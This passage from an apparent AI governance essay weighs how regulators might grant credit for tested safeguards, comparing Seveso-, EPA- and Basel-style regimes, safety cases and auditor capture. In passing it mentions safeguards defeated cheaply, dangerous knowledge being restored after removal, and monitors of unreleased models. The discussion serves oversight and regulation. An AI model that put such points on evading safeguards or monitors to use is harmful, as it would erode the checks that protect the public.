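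This is a better measure of protection against determined attackers than a miss rate, but it requires more guesswork about how many people would try, how patient they are and how much damage they would do. The paper calls the calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". When granting credit, a regulator might use attack time as an entry test and the miss rate to check whether a safeguard has become worse since the last test.

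The estimate then becomes part of a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. An inability case is an argument that the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards, while a control case relies on the safeguards, so only a control case needs this kind of credit. Some developers already promise safety cases. Under one company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), evidence about safeguards will form the basis of a safety case, which the company will review before release.

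*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. In other industries, engineers build the case from the start of design until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The paper compares this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test flights didn't crash. It also objects to turning safety cases into fixed standards, since the method is supposed to be flexible.

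Their first criticism supports giving more weight to how a developer builds and maintains a safeguard, as nuclear regulators do with pumps. The second conflicts with a credit rule, which needs fixed conditions. That criticism and the rule can coexist if the safety case explains the whole system and the rule caps how much any one safeguard can contribute to the case. A developer could then argue freely about its design but couldn't claim a thousandfold risk reduction from a filter.

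### One model under three kinds of credit

The same tested safeguard could affect a developer's duties in very different ways. In the earlier example, 100 people a year would try to use a model for a certain crime, and the expected harm without safeguards is $20 million a year.

Suppose the developer removes the most dangerous material from the training data. Even with the filters off, and after testers have tried to teach the model what it lacks, only 0.4% of attempts would now succeed instead of 2%, which reduces the expected harm to $4 million. The developer also runs the two filters. A regulator could treat this model in three ways:

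- **Seveso-style credit.** Training compute sets the tier, and safeguards count only towards duties within it.
- **EPA-style credit.** A model moves to the lighter tier if its expected harm is below $5 million with every removable safeguard switched off.
- **Basel-style credit.** Compute sets the tier, but the developer must also hold a reserve equal to a year's expected harm after credit.

| | Seveso-style | EPA-style | Basel-style |
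|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the data | Helps to meet the duty to reduce risk | Moves the model to the lighter tier | Cuts the reserve from $20 million to $4 million |
| Effect of the filters | Helps to meet the same duty, and may earn less frequent audits | None | Cuts the reserve to $1 million, where the floor applies |
| If the filters fail | Audits return to normal | No change | Reserve returns to $4 million |
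| If someone restores the dangerous knowledge | The strict duties still apply | The model has only light duties | The reserve is a twentieth of the expected harm |

Without the floor, the Basel-style reserve would be $400,000, a tenth of $4 million. This option gives the developer the steadiest reason to improve, since each better safeguard saves money until the cap or floor applies. It also depends most on uncertain estimates, such as the number of people who would try. A reserve helps pay for harm but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

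The EPA-style option needs only one measurement, taken with the filters off, and it rewards the change that is hardest to undo. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how other safety-critical industries similarly put inherently safe design ahead of protective devices. But the same effort would earn no credit if it reduced the expected harm only to $6 million. The regulator would also have to keep testing models in the lighter tier, in case later training brought the dangerous knowledge back.

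Under the Seveso-style option, a developer with excellent safeguards stays in the same tier as a careless one. The reward for good safeguards could still be large, because credit within a tier could include permission to offer a dangerous function to the public instead of only to vetted customers.

The Seveso-style option looks best for now because it does the least damage if the tests are wrong, and because there is still little evidence on joint failures. The EPA-style option could suit the few cases where a developer can show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, as long as testing continues. Graded credit makes more sense for a duty where a mistake would do little harm, such as how often to repeat an audit.

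Kierans and colleagues suggest another reward, modelled on American nuclear law. A federal body would certify developers that document their safety practices well, and certified developers would get a cap on their liability. This could persuade companies to open their records without a legal order. But the developer would bear less of the cost if a certified safeguard failed, so the certificate would need to be at least as hard to earn as any other credit.

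### Would the numbers be false precision?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of harm. A 2% miss rate looks scientific even if the test attacks were poor. Officials may forget the doubts behind the figure once it is in a regulation.

A deliberately coarse rule can meet part of this objection. In the example, estimates from 60-fold to 2,500-fold all earn the same tenfold credit, so nobody gains from arguing over estimates within that range. The separate scales suggested earlier would avoid comparing different kinds of harm.

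A company that calls its safeguards "sufficient" without giving numbers has still made an estimate, but one that nobody else can check. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that thresholds for measured effectiveness allow more transparent decisions about releasing a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes Basel-style buffers for AI, concedes that Basel's risk weights are imperfect too. It argues that such estimates are useful because companies have to make and document them, tie them to specific controls and submit them to outside review. To limit gaming, it suggests standard tables of factors, two forms of disclosure and audit rights for third parties.

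The objection still applies to the cap. The tenfold limit is a convention from the process industry, where nobody is searching for the input that makes a safeguard fail. FAR.AI found that less than $300 was enough to defeat the safeguards of two leading models, so those safeguards deserved roughly no credit against an attacker with $300. The entry test therefore matters more than the cap, and a safeguard that fails it should get zero credit even if it blocks 98% of ordinary attempts.

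### Could developers capture the assessors?

An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on audits that companies called external even though the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Credit would make this problem worse, because a favourable report would be worth money.

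Paying an auditor the same fee whatever the result helps, but Brundage and colleagues do not think it is enough, since the auditor may still hope for future work. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the company, waiting periods for people who move between the auditor and the company, and research into other ways of paying auditors. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. They note that such a limit may be hard to apply in AI because there are few leading developers to audit.

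One proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board created after the Enron scandal to oversee company auditors. This body could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Other proposals include paying assessors from a common fund, having the regulator assign them in rotation, and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings. Assignment by the regulator seems the most important of these for a credit rule, because it stops developers from choosing the assessor who gives the largest credit.

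Replacing private assessors with government ones would not be enough, because public officials can also ignore problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

A stronger defence is to make a lenient report easy to disprove. A developer could pay a public reward to anyone who gets past a credited safeguard, and the regulator could suspend the credit automatically once a second team reproduced the result. As with the Basel rule on margin disputes, nobody would have to find the assessor or the developer at fault. This would work well for public products, which thousands of people can attack. But outsiders can't test a monitor that watches an unreleased model inside the company, so credit for that kind of safeguard would still depend on the honesty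 of a few assessors with access.
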